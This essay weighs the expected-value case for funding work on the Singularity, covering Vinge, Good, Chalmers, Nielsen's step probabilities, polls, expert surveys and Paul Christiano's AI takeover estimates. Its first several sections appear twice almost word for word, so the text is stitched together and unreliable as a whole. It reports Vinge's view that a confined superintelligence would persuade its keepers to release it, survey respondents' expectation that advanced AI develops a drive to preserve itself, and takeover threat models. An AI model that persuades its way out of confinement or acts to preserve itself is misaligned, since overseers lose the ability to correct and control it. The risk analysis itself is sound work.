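# Supporting work on the Singularity while its credibility is in doubt: the expected-value argument

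## The argument and the three probabilities in it

The Singularity is a hypothetical transformation of the world that would follow if machines reached human intelligence and then rapidly improved themselves far beyond it. Scientists and philosophers disagree about whether it will happen, and most other people have no good way to tell. Supporters of work on the problem argue that it still makes sense for these people to want somebody working on it, and perhaps to help pay for the work, before anyone has proved that the Singularity is coming, provided that its effects would be very large and its chance is more than negligible. Whether this also justifies a donation to a small organisation depends on probabilities that people often treat as one.

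### What the Singularity would be

The best-known statement of the idea comes from the mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge. Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, predicted machines of greater than human intelligence within thirty years, and to pin himself down he added that he would be surprised to see them before 2005 or after 2030. Nielsen, in *What should a reasonable person believe about the Singularity?*, breaks Vinge's sequence into three steps:

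- A: people build computers of at least human intelligence.
- B: those computers rapidly and repeatedly raise their own intelligence, until they are far more intelligent than human beings.
- C: this transforms the world so thoroughly that nobody would recognise it.

Each step needs the one before it, so someone can expect human-level machines and still reject the rest.

Step B rests on a point that the statistician I. J. Good made in 1965. Designing machines is an intellectual task, so a machine that outdid people at every intellectual task would also design better machines than people could. Its successor would be a better designer still, and so on. Good called this an "intelligence explosion". The philosopher David Chalmers later stated the reasoning more carefully. In *The Singularity*, his 2012 reply to critics, he argues that human-level AI would lead to AI somewhat above the human level,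 and that this would lead to AI as far beyond the smartest people as people are beyond a mouse. He allows centuries for AI to reach the human level and decades for the steps after it. He assumes throughout that there are no "defeaters", meaning disasters, shortages of resources or a lack of interest that would stop the process.

The outcome need not be bad. Good hoped for a machine docile enough to tell people how to control it. Vinge thought this hope naive. He argued that such a machine would no more be humanity's tool than humans are the tools of rabbits. Confining it would fail, in his view, because a machine that thinks a million times faster than its keepers would eventually persuade them to release it. Building strict rules into its mind would make it less capable than machines without such rules, and competition between companies and governments would favour the more capable machines.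 Vinge listed human extinction among the possible results. Such a result is usually called an existential catastrophe, a term that covers extinction and any comparably permanent loss of humanity's prospects.

Vinge was less certain than his predictions suggest. He allowed that there might never be a Singularity if the physicist Roger Penrose or the philosopher John Searle was right that machines cannot think as people do, or if single neurons did far more computing than most researchers supposed. In the latter case, the brain might have been ten billion times as powerful as the computers of 1992. He also thought that humans could not stop the Singularity but could influence how it began, as a small push can determine where an avalanche starts. He admitted that the right push might not be clear.

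Many donors encountered the argument through the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, a small charity founded in 2000. *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, by Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues, gives the Institute's purpose as reducing the risk of a catastrophe from an intelligence explosion. The Institute later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, changing its name to avoid confusion with Singularity University, which had just bought its annual conference (MIRI 2013). It took donations from the public for a problem that almost nobody else was working on, and it sought donors who compare charities by the good they do per dollar. In its December 2010 appeal, the *Tallinn-Evans $125,000 Singularity Challenge*, it asked readers whether they were interested in "optimal philanthropy". Jaan Tallinn, a founder of Skype, and the software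 executive Edwin Evans promised to match every gift up to $125,000, when the Institute's yearly budget was around $500,000. On the forum LessWrong, donors reported their gifts, including $100 from a student and a cheque for $13,200, and argued at length about whether the reasoning behind the gifts was any good.

### Credence, expected value and stakes

The argument uses a few terms from decision theory, which a house fire can illustrate. Suppose a fire would cost the owner $300,000. That sum is the *stakes*, the difference in value between the bad thing happening and not happening. Suppose also that, given what she knows about the wiring, she puts the chance of a fire this year at 2 in 1,000. That is her *credence*, the probability a person gives to a claim in light of their evidence. The *expected value* of a situation is the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability.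 The owner loses either $300,000 or nothing, so her expected loss is 0.002 × $300,000, or $600. Insurance at a few hundred dollars a year can therefore be a sensible purchase even if she is 99.8 percent sure she won't have a fire this year.

But insurance only pays for the damage, and nobody can insure against extinction. A closer comparison is an electrician who offers to repair the wiring for $100, reducing the chance of fire from 2 in 1,000 to 1 in 1,000. The repair is worth 0.001 × $300,000 = $300, so the homeowner should buy it. The decision depends on how much the repair *changes* the chance of fire. If the electrician could not reach the fault, the house would be just as likely to burn and the $100 would be wasted.

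### The argument in premises

Set out in order, the case for supporting work on the Singularity runs like this:

1. The outcome would be enormous. A Singularity that went badly could be an existential catastrophe.
2. The probability of that catastrophe is not negligible.
3. Work done now can lower that probability.
4. Expected value should guide decisions, so when the stakes are enormous even a modest reduction in probability is worth a good deal of effort.
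5. Therefore somebody should do the work.
6. Therefore other people should support those who do it, even if they doubt that the Singularity will happen.

A commenter on the Tallinn-Evans Challenge gave a shorter version of the argument, using the forum's word "FOOM" for rapid self-improvement. The commenter reasoned that FOOM is possible, that FOOM means annihilation, and that expected value should guide decisions, so people should act to reduce the danger. To extend the argument to supporting the Singularity Institute, the commenter added the premises that there is a way to turn annihilation into paradise and that the Institute is making the strongest known effort to find it. The first and last premises are too weak, because something possible may still have a negligible probability, and the strongest known effort may still achieve nothing.

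Another commenter complained that nobody had said what FOOM was, including whether it took hours or weeks and from what starting point. He recalled someone who had put its probability at 0.001 and then conceded, when pressed, that he had no clear idea which events the number covered. That seems a fair complaint about premise 2, because a credence has to be in something definite, and people who give different numbers may be talking about different things.

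The step from 5 to 6 is also questionable. Chalmers defends something close to 5. He writes that if there is even a 1 percent chance of a singularity in the next century, at least a hundred people or so should be thinking hard about it now. He grants that their thinking may not improve the outcome, but replies that nobody can judge whether it will without first doing a fair amount of it. This is a good reason to fund a first hundred people, but it gives much less guidance about whether to fund more, or which hundred to choose. Chalmers is also happy for thousands of others to think about the internet and millions about the environment.

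### Three probabilities

Someone who says that the Singularity "probably won't happen, but might" has spoken to only one of the probabilities that bear on a donation. There are at least three:

- **The danger is real.** Without special effort, the Singularity would come and would end in an existential catastrophe.
- **Effort could avert it.** If the danger is real, everything that everyone does about it, taken together, would be enough to prevent the catastrophe.
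- **This donation makes the difference.** The catastrophe would happen without this particular gift and would not happen with it.

The last of these is the donor's *marginal difference*, the change in the probability of catastrophe that one further donation or worker causes. It can be tiny even when catastrophe is quite likely. The following example uses invented round numbers and a donor with $500 to give.

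| Step | Assumed chance | Chance of everything so far |
|---|---|---|
| The danger is real | 1 in 10 | 1 in 10 |
| If so, the combined effort averts it | 1 in 10 | 1 in 100 |
| If so, the Singularity Institute's share of the work was decisive | 1 in 100 | 1 in 10,000 |
| If so, a $500 gift, a thousandth of its yearly budget, was decisive | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000,000 |

The last two rows are crude because they assume that each dollar adds equally to the chance of success, but they still show which estimates most affect the answer. If the donor became certain that the danger is real, her marginal difference would rise from 1 in 10 million to 1 in a million, the most that any evidence about the danger could raise it. The later rows could each be wrong by much more than a factor of ten. Most of the public argument is about whether the Singularity is credible at all, but that may matter less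 to her decision than how well the Institute spends its money. The final figure could even be negative if the work did harm.

GiveWell, which researches charities for donors, made this distinction early. In GiveWell's *Singularity Summit* (2010), its co-founder Holden Karnofsky wrote that artificial intelligence carried enormous risks and that it was a shame so many people laughed off discussion of them, but that he did not consider the Institute a strong opportunity for a donor. A reader, Paul Crowley, suggested that for anyone who cares about total welfare, a charity that reduced existential risk even slightly would beat the best charity for people alive today. Karnofsky agreed with the statement taken literally, but saw an "enormous gulf" between it and the conclusion that such charities are the best ones to support. It bothered him that the arguments he heard would have sounded equally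 good whatever the plan and whoever the staff. I think that is the right test to apply here, or at least a very useful one, because an argument that considers only the danger supports every organisation with the right mission statement equally, including useless ones.

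## The argument and the three probabilities in it

The Singularity is a hypothetical transformation of the world that would follow if machines reached human intelligence and then rapidly improved themselves far beyond it. Scientists and philosophers disagree about whether it will happen, and most other people have no good way to tell. Supporters of work on the problem argue that if the effects would be very large and the chance is more than negligible, it makes sense for these people to want somebody working on it, and perhaps to help pay for the work, before anyone has proved that the Singularity is coming. Whether this also justifies a donation to a small organisation depends on several probabilities that people often treat as one.

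### What the Singularity would be

The best-known statement of the idea comes from the mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge. Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, predicted machines of greater than human intelligence within thirty years, and to pin himself down he added that he would be surprised to see them before 2005 or after 2030. Nielsen, in *What should a reasonable person believe about the Singularity?*, breaks Vinge's sequence into three steps:

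- A: people build computers of at least human intelligence.
- B: those computers rapidly and repeatedly raise their own intelligence, until they are far more intelligent than human beings.
- C: this transforms the world so thoroughly that nobody would recognise it.

Each step needs the one before it, so someone can expect human-level machines and still reject the rest.

Step B rests on a point that the statistician I. J. Good made in 1965. Designing machines is an intellectual task, so a machine that outdid people at every intellectual task would also design better machines than people could. Its successor would be a better designer still, and so on. Good called this an "intelligence explosion". The philosopher David Chalmers later gave the reasoning a more careful form. In *The Singularity*, a 2012 reply to his critics, he argues that human-level AI would lead to AI above the human level,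 and that this would lead to AI as far beyond the smartest people as people are beyond a mouse. He allows centuries for reaching the human level and decades for the steps after it. Throughout, he assumes that there are no "defeaters", meaning disasters, shortages of resources or a lack of interest that would stop the process.

The Singularity would not necessarily be bad. Good hoped for a machine docile enough to tell people how to control it, but Vinge thought a superintelligent machine would no more be humanity's tool than humans are the tools of rabbits. He expected confinement to fail, because a machine that thinks a million times faster than the people confining it would eventually persuade them to let it out. He also thought that strict rules built into a machine would make it less capable than machines without them, and that human competition would favour the more dangerous models.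 He listed human extinction among the possible results. Extinction, or any comparably permanent loss of humanity's prospects, is usually called an existential catastrophe.

Vinge was less certain than his dates suggest. If the physicist Roger Penrose or the philosopher John Searle was right about the limits of machine minds, there might never be a Singularity. The same was true if single neurons did far more computing than most researchers supposed. In that case, the computers of the time might have fallen short of the brain by a factor of ten billion. Vinge also thought that humans could not stop the Singularity but could influence how it began, as a small push sets off an avalanche. He admitted that the right push might not be clear.

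Many donors met these ideas through the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, a small charity that dates from 2000. In *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues describe its purpose as reducing the risk of a catastrophe from an intelligence explosion. It is now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a name it took to avoid confusion with Singularity University, which had just acquired the Institute's annual conference (MIRI, 2013). The Institute took public donations to work on a problem that very few others were working on, and it sought support from people who compare charities by the good they do per dollar. In its December 2010 appeal, the *Tallinn-Evans $125,000 Singularity Challenge*, it asked readers whether they were interested in "optimal philanthropy". Jaan Tallinn, a founder of Skype, and Edwin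 Evans, who ran a software startup, promised to match donations up to $125,000, when the Institute's yearly budget was around $500,000. On the forum LessWrong, donors reported their gifts, including $100 from a student and a cheque for $13,200, and argued at length about whether the reasoning behind the gifts was sound.

### Credence, expected value and stakes

The argument uses a few terms from decision theory, which a house fire can illustrate. Suppose a fire would cost a homeowner $300,000. That sum is the *stakes*, the difference in value between the bad thing happening and not happening. Suppose also that, given what she knows about the wiring, she puts the chance of a fire this year at 2 in 1,000. That is her *credence*, the probability a person gives to a claim in light of their evidence. The *expected value* of a situation is the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by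 its probability. Here the outcomes are a loss of $300,000 and no loss, so her expected loss is 0.002 × $300,000, or $600. On these numbers, an insurance policy that costs less than $600 is a good buy, even if she is 99.8 percent sure that she won't claim on it.

Insurance only pays for the damage, though, and nobody can insure against extinction. A closer comparison is an electrician who offers, for $100, to reduce the chance of fire from 2 in 1,000 to 1 in 1,000. The repair is worth 0.001 × $300,000 = $300, so she should pay for it. Her decision depends on how much the repair *changes* the chance of fire. If the electrician could not reach the fault, the house would be just as likely to burn and the $100 would be wasted.

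### The argument in premises

The case for supporting work on the Singularity runs like this:

1. The outcome would be enormous. A Singularity that went badly could be an existential catastrophe.
2. The probability of that catastrophe is not negligible.
3. Work done now can lower that probability.
4. Expected value should guide decisions, so when the stakes are enormous even a modest reduction in probability is worth a good deal of effort.
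5. Therefore somebody should do the work.
6. Therefore other people should support those who do it, even if they doubt that the Singularity will happen.

A commenter on the Tallinn-Evans Challenge wrote a shorter version of the argument, using the forum's word "FOOM" for rapid self-improvement. The commenter argued that FOOM is possible, that it means annihilation, and that expected value should guide decisions, so people should act to reduce the danger. To extend the argument to the Singularity Institute, the commenter added that there is a way to turn annihilation into paradise and that the Institute is making the strongest known effort towards it. Two of these premises are too weak for the argument, because a possible event can still have a negligible probability and the strongest known effort may still achieve nothing.

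Another commenter complained that nobody had defined FOOM, including whether it took hours or weeks and from what starting point. He recalled someone who had put its probability at 0.001 and then conceded, when pressed, that it was unclear which events the number covered. That seems a fair complaint about premise 2, because a credence has to be in something definite, and people who give different numbers may have different events in mind.

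The step from 5 to 6 is also somewhat suspect. Chalmers defends something close to 5. He writes that if there is even a 1 percent chance of a singularity in the next century, at least a hundred or so people should be thinking hard about it now. He grants that their thinking may not improve the outcome, but replies that nobody can judge whether it will without first doing a fair amount of it. This is a good reason to want a first hundred people, but it gives much less guidance about whether to add more or who the hundred should be. Chalmers is happy to leave thousands of others to think about the internet and millions about the environment.

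### Three probabilities

Someone who says that the Singularity "probably won't happen, but might" has spoken to only one of the probabilities that bear on a donation. There are at least three:

- that the danger is real: without special effort, the Singularity would come and would end in an existential catastrophe;
- that effort could avert it: if the danger is real, everything that everyone does about it would together be enough;
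- that this donation makes the difference: the catastrophe would happen without this particular gift and would not happen with it.

The *marginal difference* is how much one more donation or worker changes the probability of catastrophe. It can be tiny even when catastrophe is quite likely. The following example uses invented round numbers for a donor with $500 to give.

| Step | Assumed chance | Chance of everything so far |
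|---|---|---|
| The danger is real | 1 in 10 | 1 in 10 |
| If so, the combined effort averts it | 1 in 10 | 1 in 100 |
| If so, the Singularity Institute's share of the work was decisive | 1 in 100 | 1 in 10,000 |
| If so, a $500 gift, a thousandth of its yearly budget, was decisive | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000,000 |

The last two rows are crude, since they assume that each dollar adds the same amount to the chance of success. But if the donor became certain that the danger is real, her marginal difference would rise tenfold, from 1 in 10 million to 1 in a million, and no further evidence about the danger could raise it more. The other rows could each be wrong by much more than a factor of ten, and the final figure could even be negative if the work did harm. So whether the Singularity is credible, which takes up most of the public debate, may matter less to her decision than what the Institute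 does with its money.

GiveWell, an organisation that researches charities for donors, separated these questions early. In *Singularity Summit* (2010), GiveWell's co-founder Holden Karnofsky wrote that artificial intelligence carried enormous risks and that it was a shame so many people laughed off discussion of them, but that he did not consider the Institute a strong opportunity for a donor. A reader, Paul Crowley, asked how, for anyone who cares about total welfare, the best charity for people alive today could match one that reduced existential risk even slightly. Karnofsky agreed with the point taken literally, but saw an "enormous gulf" between it and the conclusion that such charities are the best ones to support. It bothered him that the arguments he heard would have sounded equally good whatever the plan and whoever the staff. This is a useful test, because an argument based only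 on the danger supports every organisation that says it aims to reduce it, however ineffective.

A doubter on the Tallinn-Evans thread estimated every step in the chain: a 0.1 percent chance of rapid self-improvement, a 5 percent chance that it would then threaten humanity's existence, a 0.01 percent chance that the Institute would prevent this, and a 60 percent chance that the Institute was trustworthy. The doubter multiplied these to get 3 in a billion and took that to be the chance that a donation would work. Another commenter pointed out that the calculation didn't include a donation, and asked how much the 0.01 percent would change if the Institute's revenue changed. The doubter accepted the correction and guessed that a billion dollars would raise it to 10 percent. A supporter of the Institute replied that the number might be small, but asked whether any other organisation's was higher.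 That is a reasonable answer to anyone who thinks a small number settles the matter by itself, though the donor then has to estimate other organisations' numbers too.

### How small a chance is enough

In the moderate version of the argument, a *significant* probability is enough to justify effort. Chalmers's 1 percent and the homeowner are both examples of this version. The risk analysts Barrett and Baum (2017) take roughly the same view in *Risk Analysis and Risk Management for the Artificial Superintelligence Research and Development*, where they hold that such scenarios deserve attention even at low probability. The match is only rough because attention is a smaller commitment than funding.

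In the extreme version of the argument, even an infinitesimal chance is enough, because the stakes outweigh any improbability. One commenter on the Tallinn-Evans thread came close to this when explaining the Institute's reasoning. If $500 gave the Institute an extra 1 in 7 billion chance of saving 7 billion people, the gift would be worth as much as saving one life for certain, and more if future people counted. The multiplication is correct, but as a critic in the thread saw, nobody can tell a 1 in 7 billion chance of helping from an equally small chance of making things worse. At this extreme the argument starts to resemble Pascal's mugging, in which you seem obliged to act on the promise of a huge payoff even though the promise is almost certainly false.

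A small marginal difference does not by itself commit a donor to the extreme version. Nick Beckstead, commenting on the GiveWell post, pointed out that a voter in some American swing states has roughly a 1 in 10 million chance of deciding a presidential election, and nobody thinks voting there is a mugging. The chance is small because millions of voters share the decision. The 1 in 10 million in the table is small for a similar reason, since it comes from dividing fairly ordinary probabilities among many contributions. A donor who reached the same figure because she thought the danger itself had a 1 in 10 million chance of being real would be in a much weaker position. Beckstead conceded that the comparison is imperfect, since many people vote and few work on existential risk.

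### What "nobody knows" can mean

People who say the public is uncertain about the Singularity may mean that most people have no opinion about it. That is probably true, but it is evidence of almost nothing except what people pay attention to.

They may instead mean that experts disagree, which does bear on the probability. Chalmers sorted the 26 articles that responded to his original paper and found about four that endorsed a singularity as likely, about eleven that were sympathetic, three that were mildly sceptical and seven that rejected the idea outright. By his count, only three of those seven engaged with his arguments in detail. He was classifying replies to his own work, and contributors to a symposium are not a random sample of experts, but people who had thought about the question were still divided.

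Or they may mean that they cannot judge for themselves. The doubter with the 3-in-a-billion estimate said this, and planned to learn more probability theory before giving any large sum. This kind of uncertainty comes from the limits of the reader's own knowledge, and the reader can reduce it by studying or by relying on someone better placed to judge.

Doubt of any of these kinds is never itself a reason to act. A reader of Nielsen's essay, which puts reasonable estimates anywhere from 0.2 percent to about 70 percent, worried that the same method would give respectable odds to any "tea-cups in the sky" that nobody could rule out. Nielsen answered with the philosopher Bertrand Russell's teapot, moved to an orbit around Saturn. People can give that teapot a very low probability because they know that very few spacecraft have gone there, and that the designers work to such tight weight limits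 that they would have noticed a teapot. Nobody has comparable knowledge against the Singularity, so a sceptic should hesitate to put its chance near zero. The positive case still has to come from reasons such as Good's point about machines that design machines. If those reasons have some force, doubt about them lowers the expected value of the work but doesn't reduce it to zero, and a donor who ignores the risk is, as Beckstead put it, also making a choice.

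## Setting a probability when the public and the experts disagree

There are no past Singularities to count, so the donor can't estimate the chance of a bad one the way an insurer estimates the chance of a house fire. She still needs some figure for the first of her three probabilities, that the danger is real. She can build it from smaller estimates or take it from people who know more than she does. If neither works, she can just ask whether the probability is above some minimum.

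### Building the number from steps

Michael Nielsen builds it up in *What should a reasonable person believe about the Singularity?* He gives each of the steps A, B and C a probability on the assumption that the one before it has happened. Write p(B|A) for the probability of B given A. Since C cannot happen without B, and B cannot happen without A,

p(C) = p(A) × p(B|A) × p(C|B).

He sets a limit of 100 years to make the question definite. He asks which values for the three terms a reasonable person could hold, meaning someone who admits how little anyone understands about brains and machine intelligence. He doesn't defend any single value for them.

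| Step | Sceptic | Enthusiast | Moderate range |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: human-level machines within 100 years | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.2 to 0.8 |
| B, if A happens: rapid self-improvement | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.2 to 0.8 |
| C, if B happens: a transformed world | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.3 to 0.8 |
| All three | 0.2% | 73% | 1% to 51% |

Nielsen set these limits out of concern about overconfidence. He cites a 1960 experiment in which people who were completely certain that they could spell a word got it right only 80 percent of the time. In his view, anyone who puts the chance of human-level AI at 1 percent is claiming an insight into thought and computers that nobody has yet. An estimate of 99 percent leaves too little room for an unknown bottleneck or for a collapse of civilisation, which Nielsen gives at least a few percent over a century. He was most struck by the bottom of the range, 1 in 500, which requires taking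 the sceptical end of all three steps and is still too large to dismiss.

Several readers thought the method itself had produced the answer. One wrote that if every reasonable probability lies between 1/5 and 4/5, then any three of them multiply to something between 0.8 and 51 percent, whatever the topic. Nielsen replied that he could easily think of events with reasonable probabilities outside those limits. An anonymous critic then extended the objection by adding more steps, such as civilisation keeping its industry, somebody inventing the software, the hardware becoming fast enough, and the law allowing the machine to rewrite itself. Seven steps at 0.1 to 0.9 each would give anything from 1 in 10 million to 48 percent. The sceptic's figure would fall by a factor of 20,000 without any new information about AI.

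Nielsen answered that the arithmetic doesn't allow this. If someone inserts a new step between B and C, the probabilities of the two shorter steps must multiply to the old p(C|B), so neither can be lower than that. Anyone who gives each shorter step a new, low probability has changed their estimate of p(C|B), and should check whether they believe the result. He tried this with four extra hurdles after the first human-level machine, each with a probability of 0.5. These multiply to 1/16, which would mean that people build such machines and then, with a probability of about 94 percent, keep them locked away. That has almost never happened with an important technology. He had also tried several breakdowns of step A and couldn't get its probability far below 0.1 without a strained assumption, though he allowed that a more careful model might.

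He is right about the mathematics, but another reader objected that people's estimates don't obey the equation. If someone estimates the probability of the whole and then of the parts, the two answers probably won't match. People also avoid very small numbers, because they can't feel the difference between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 10 million. If the estimate for every part has the same bias, adding parts makes the error worse, so this reader would rather ask for the whole directly. Nielsen did not reply to the comment. It seems sensible to estimate both ways, and to worry if the results are far apart.

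The teapot objection did less damage. The reader who had raised it accepted Nielsen's reply and wrote back that his scepticism had shrunk somewhat.

The donor also has to convert Nielsen's probability of a Singularity into a probability of catastrophe. One commenter guessed that a Singularity would have a 1 to 50 percent chance of wiping out most life on Earth. Multiplying that by Nielsen's moderate range gives 0.01 to 25 percent. This is an honest estimate, but the top of the range is 2,500 times the bottom.

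### What the evidence of 2026 does to the steps

Step A looks a good deal more likely now than when Nielsen wrote, around 2010. Through its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), the Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys AI scientists, economists and policy researchers, as well as members of the public and about 60 superforecasters, who have unusually good records in forecasting tournaments. In the survey behind *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), which ran in April and May, the median expert gave an 80 percent chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence exists. Under the survey's demanding definition, the system has to beat nine out of ten professionals at almost all the non-physical work in every such occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. If it does arrive, the median expert expects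 it in 2050, with a one in four chance that it arrives by 2039.

These forecasts may underestimate how fast AI is improving. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, measures the longest software tasks, in hours of expert human work, that a model can complete 80 percent of the time. The figure was 1.5 hours when the survey opened, and the experts' median forecast for the end of 2026 was 3.4 hours. On May 8, before the survey closed, METR added a result of 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

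If the donor changes only the first row of Nielsen's table, setting A to 0.8, the sceptic's product rises from 0.2 to 1.6 percent and the moderate range becomes 5 to 51 percent. The top of that range hardly moves because a moderate person could already have put A at 0.8. So progress since 2010 has mostly made the low estimates harder to defend.

Step B is less certain. For *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, Müller and Bostrom (2016) questioned four groups of experts in 2012 and 2013. The experts expected superintelligence less than 30 years after human-level machines. Thirty years is much longer than Vinge had in mind. B depends on how well AI does AI research, and Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* compares forecasts with results on five tests related to this ability. The median forecast for 2025 was mostly accurate. Of the forecasters, 90 percent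 expected human-level machine intelligence by 2040. Their accuracy supports the view that these abilities are growing about as fast as people who expect human-level AI soon have assumed. It doesn't settle whether the growth will become self-reinforcing, and reasonable people can now differ more on B than on any other step.

One LEAP question nearly covers the whole chain. It uses a scale on which credit cards are a technology of the decade, electricity is a technology of the century, agriculture is a technology of the millennium, and the rise of humans, at the top, is a technology of the epoch. On average, experts gave AI an 11 percent chance of reaching the top level by 2040, and superforecasters gave it 8.5 percent. Both groups' forecasts had moved up the scale in nine months, the superforecasters' by more. The top level differs slightly from Nielsen's C because it describes AI's effects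 and not how AI came to have them. Still, someone who accepts 11 percent by 2040 can hardly justify 1.6 percent for the century.

### Polls of the public

Most Americans now tell pollsters they are worried about AI. The Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found in late September that 73 percent were concerned about a potential threat to human survival. In a poll two weeks earlier, about two-thirds saw at least a moderate risk that AI could destroy humanity, according to Anadolu Agency's report in The Express Tribune, *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026). A 2025 Gallup survey had found people evenly split, with 49 percent calling AI just the latest in a long line of useful technologies and 49 percent calling it something different that threatens people and society, according to BetaNews' *Half of Americans think AI is a threat,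 the other half don't* (2025). YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that the share of concerned liberals has risen from 42 to 61 percent since 2023, while the share of concerned conservatives went from 45 to 44 percent.

Concern is a poor guide to credence, though, since someone who puts the risk at 1 percent may worry more than someone who puts it at 30 percent. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) discusses a poll of 3,008 registered voters from May and June in which the two were only loosely connected. It found that 27 percent thought human extinction because of AI was likely, but only 6 percent named AI as one of their two most important issues. A quarter of the voters thought extinction likely and left AI off their list. Perhaps they don't mean by "likely" what a gambler would mean, or perhaps people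 don't act on beliefs of this size. The public's median estimates of existential risk have also been as far apart as 5 percent and 1 in 15 million, depending on how researchers phrased the question. The donor can learn from polls how people feel about AI, but they give her very little help in setting a probability.

### Surveys of specialists

The usual source for AI researchers' views is still a 2023 survey of 2,778 people who had published at leading venues. About half of them, 1,321, gave a probability that future AI advances would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of humanity. Others received variants of the question, such as one with a hundred-year limit. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ*, all three versions had a median of 5 or 10 percent, so rewording the question changed the researchers' answers much less than the public's.

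Later surveys asked different people about slightly different events. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reports a LEAP survey from May and June on the chance that AI would directly cause the deaths of more than a tenth of humanity within five years. Panellists gave one answer for a world in which AI progress up to 2030 is slow and AI remains a capable assistant, and another for a world in which progress is rapid and AI matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical tasks. The *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines*, from February 2026, covers 59 attendees of a summit on existential risk. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports how an audience at Harvard answered a version of the 2023 question before the event began.

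| Who answered | Event | Median |
|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, 2023 | Extinction or severe disempowerment, at any time | 5% |
| LEAP experts, if progress is slow | AI kills over 10% of humanity, by 2100 | 2% |
| LEAP experts, if progress is rapid | AI kills over 10% of humanity, by 2100 | 10% |
| AI safety leaders | Extinction or permanent disempowerment, before 2100 | 25% |
| Harvard audience | Extinction or severe disempowerment | 40–60% |

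In the table, estimates are higher for groups with a larger share of people who chose to work on the risk or to spend an evening on it. One commenter on the safety leaders' survey objected that the organisers had partly invited people who already shared their outlook and had given them memos to read before polling them. The organisers replied that many attendees had probably answered before reading the memos, but agreed that an event about existential risk selects for people who take it seriously.

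How a survey defines catastrophe matters nearly as much. In *Prioritizing risks from AI*, 272 experts judged that 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk had more than a 10 percent chance of causing catastrophic outcomes by 2030. A loss of $100 billion could count as catastrophic, which helps explain why these estimates sound far gloomier than LEAP's. The median expert on LEAP's panel gave a 62 percent chance that by 2050 AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage. The figures for the deaths of a tenth of humanity by the same year were 1 percent with slow progress and 5 percent with rapid progress.

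### Why the experts disagree

The medians also don't show how widely individual estimates vary. Among prominent researchers, Roman Yampolskiy puts the chance of catastrophe at 99 percent and Yann LeCun at effectively zero. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) investigated the reasons for such differences ("P(doom)" is slang for the probability of an AI catastrophe). Field emailed a questionnaire to 1,090 people, mostly people who had published machine-learning papers, and got 111 replies. Two-thirds came from academics, 16 percent from industry and 9 percent from safety researchers.

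The respondents' beliefs fell into two clusters. Some saw AI as a tool that will have no goals of its own and that people can always switch off, and they tended to think others overstate the catastrophic risks. Others saw advanced AI as an agent that will develop a drive to preserve itself. Despite this split, 77 percent of all respondents said technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, although 43 percent also thought people overstate those risks.

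Field suspects that much of the scepticism comes from not knowing the arguments. About 63 percent of respondents knew at most the name of "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with very different aims will tend to adopt the same sub-goals, such as staying switched on. Respondents were also asked about "scalable oversight", which means supervising systems more capable than their supervisors. Of those who knew the term well, 15 percent thought that people could always turn off a misbehaving AI, compared with 41 percent of the rest.

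This evidence is suggestive but fairly weak. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and thinking the risks overstated was −0.23, so each accounts for only about 5 percent of the variation in the other. It is also unclear which causes which, since people who already worry about AI have more reason to learn the vocabulary. Field recruited most of the safety researchers through a fellowship in AI safety. Respondents' views barely changed after they read a short passage about AI risk.

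An earlier project gives a better reason to doubt that ignorance explains the gap. For *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people who disagreed about the risk. The worried group, all specialists, put the probability of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20 percent, while the sceptics, mostly superforecasters, put it at 0.12 percent. Each participant spent dozens of hours on the question and learned to summarise the other side's arguments well, but the two groups still disagreed. So a donor is unlikely to settle the matter by reading the standard arguments, and people who disagree with her may have read them too.

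### A 10 percent chance within a year

The most alarming recent estimate from a leading researcher comes from Paul Christiano, who invented the now standard method of training AI on human feedback and has just joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation. In a lecture in Toronto in November 2026, he said there was a high risk of an AI takeover within three years. By his definition, which Wells (2026) quotes in *Driverless*, a takeover means that AI systems with goals of their own run things on Earth as humans do now, and a person who wanted to stop them would be as helpless as a private citizen against the US military. Christiano thought it reasonably likely that many people would die during the takeover or soon afterwards.

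Christiano puts the chance of an AI takeover at 10 percent within one year and, if AI companies fail to take steps to prevent it, nearly 50 percent within three (EconoTimes, *Christiano Puts Three-Year AI Takeover Odds Near 50%*, 2026). In an interview with Patel (*Paul Christiano*, 2026), he gave a 1 in 3 chance that, without a slowdown, AI powerful enough to overthrow the government would exist within a year. In Nielsen's terms, Christiano thinks A and B could be complete by the end of 2027. If a takeover requires a system of that kind, his one-year figures imply roughly a 30 percent chance of a takeover once such a system exists. He also thinks no single current approach has better than even odds of keeping a superintelligence under control.

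The LEAP experts saw much less danger in the near future. Their median probability of an AI catastrophe by 2030 was 0.08 percent with slow progress and 1 percent with rapid progress. Some of the difference comes from the question, because Christiano would count a takeover that killed nobody and LEAP would not. Timing may also explain some of it, since the panel answered about half a year before he spoke. But he thinks a takeover would quite possibly be deadly, so their estimates would probably still be far apart if they answered the same question on the same day.

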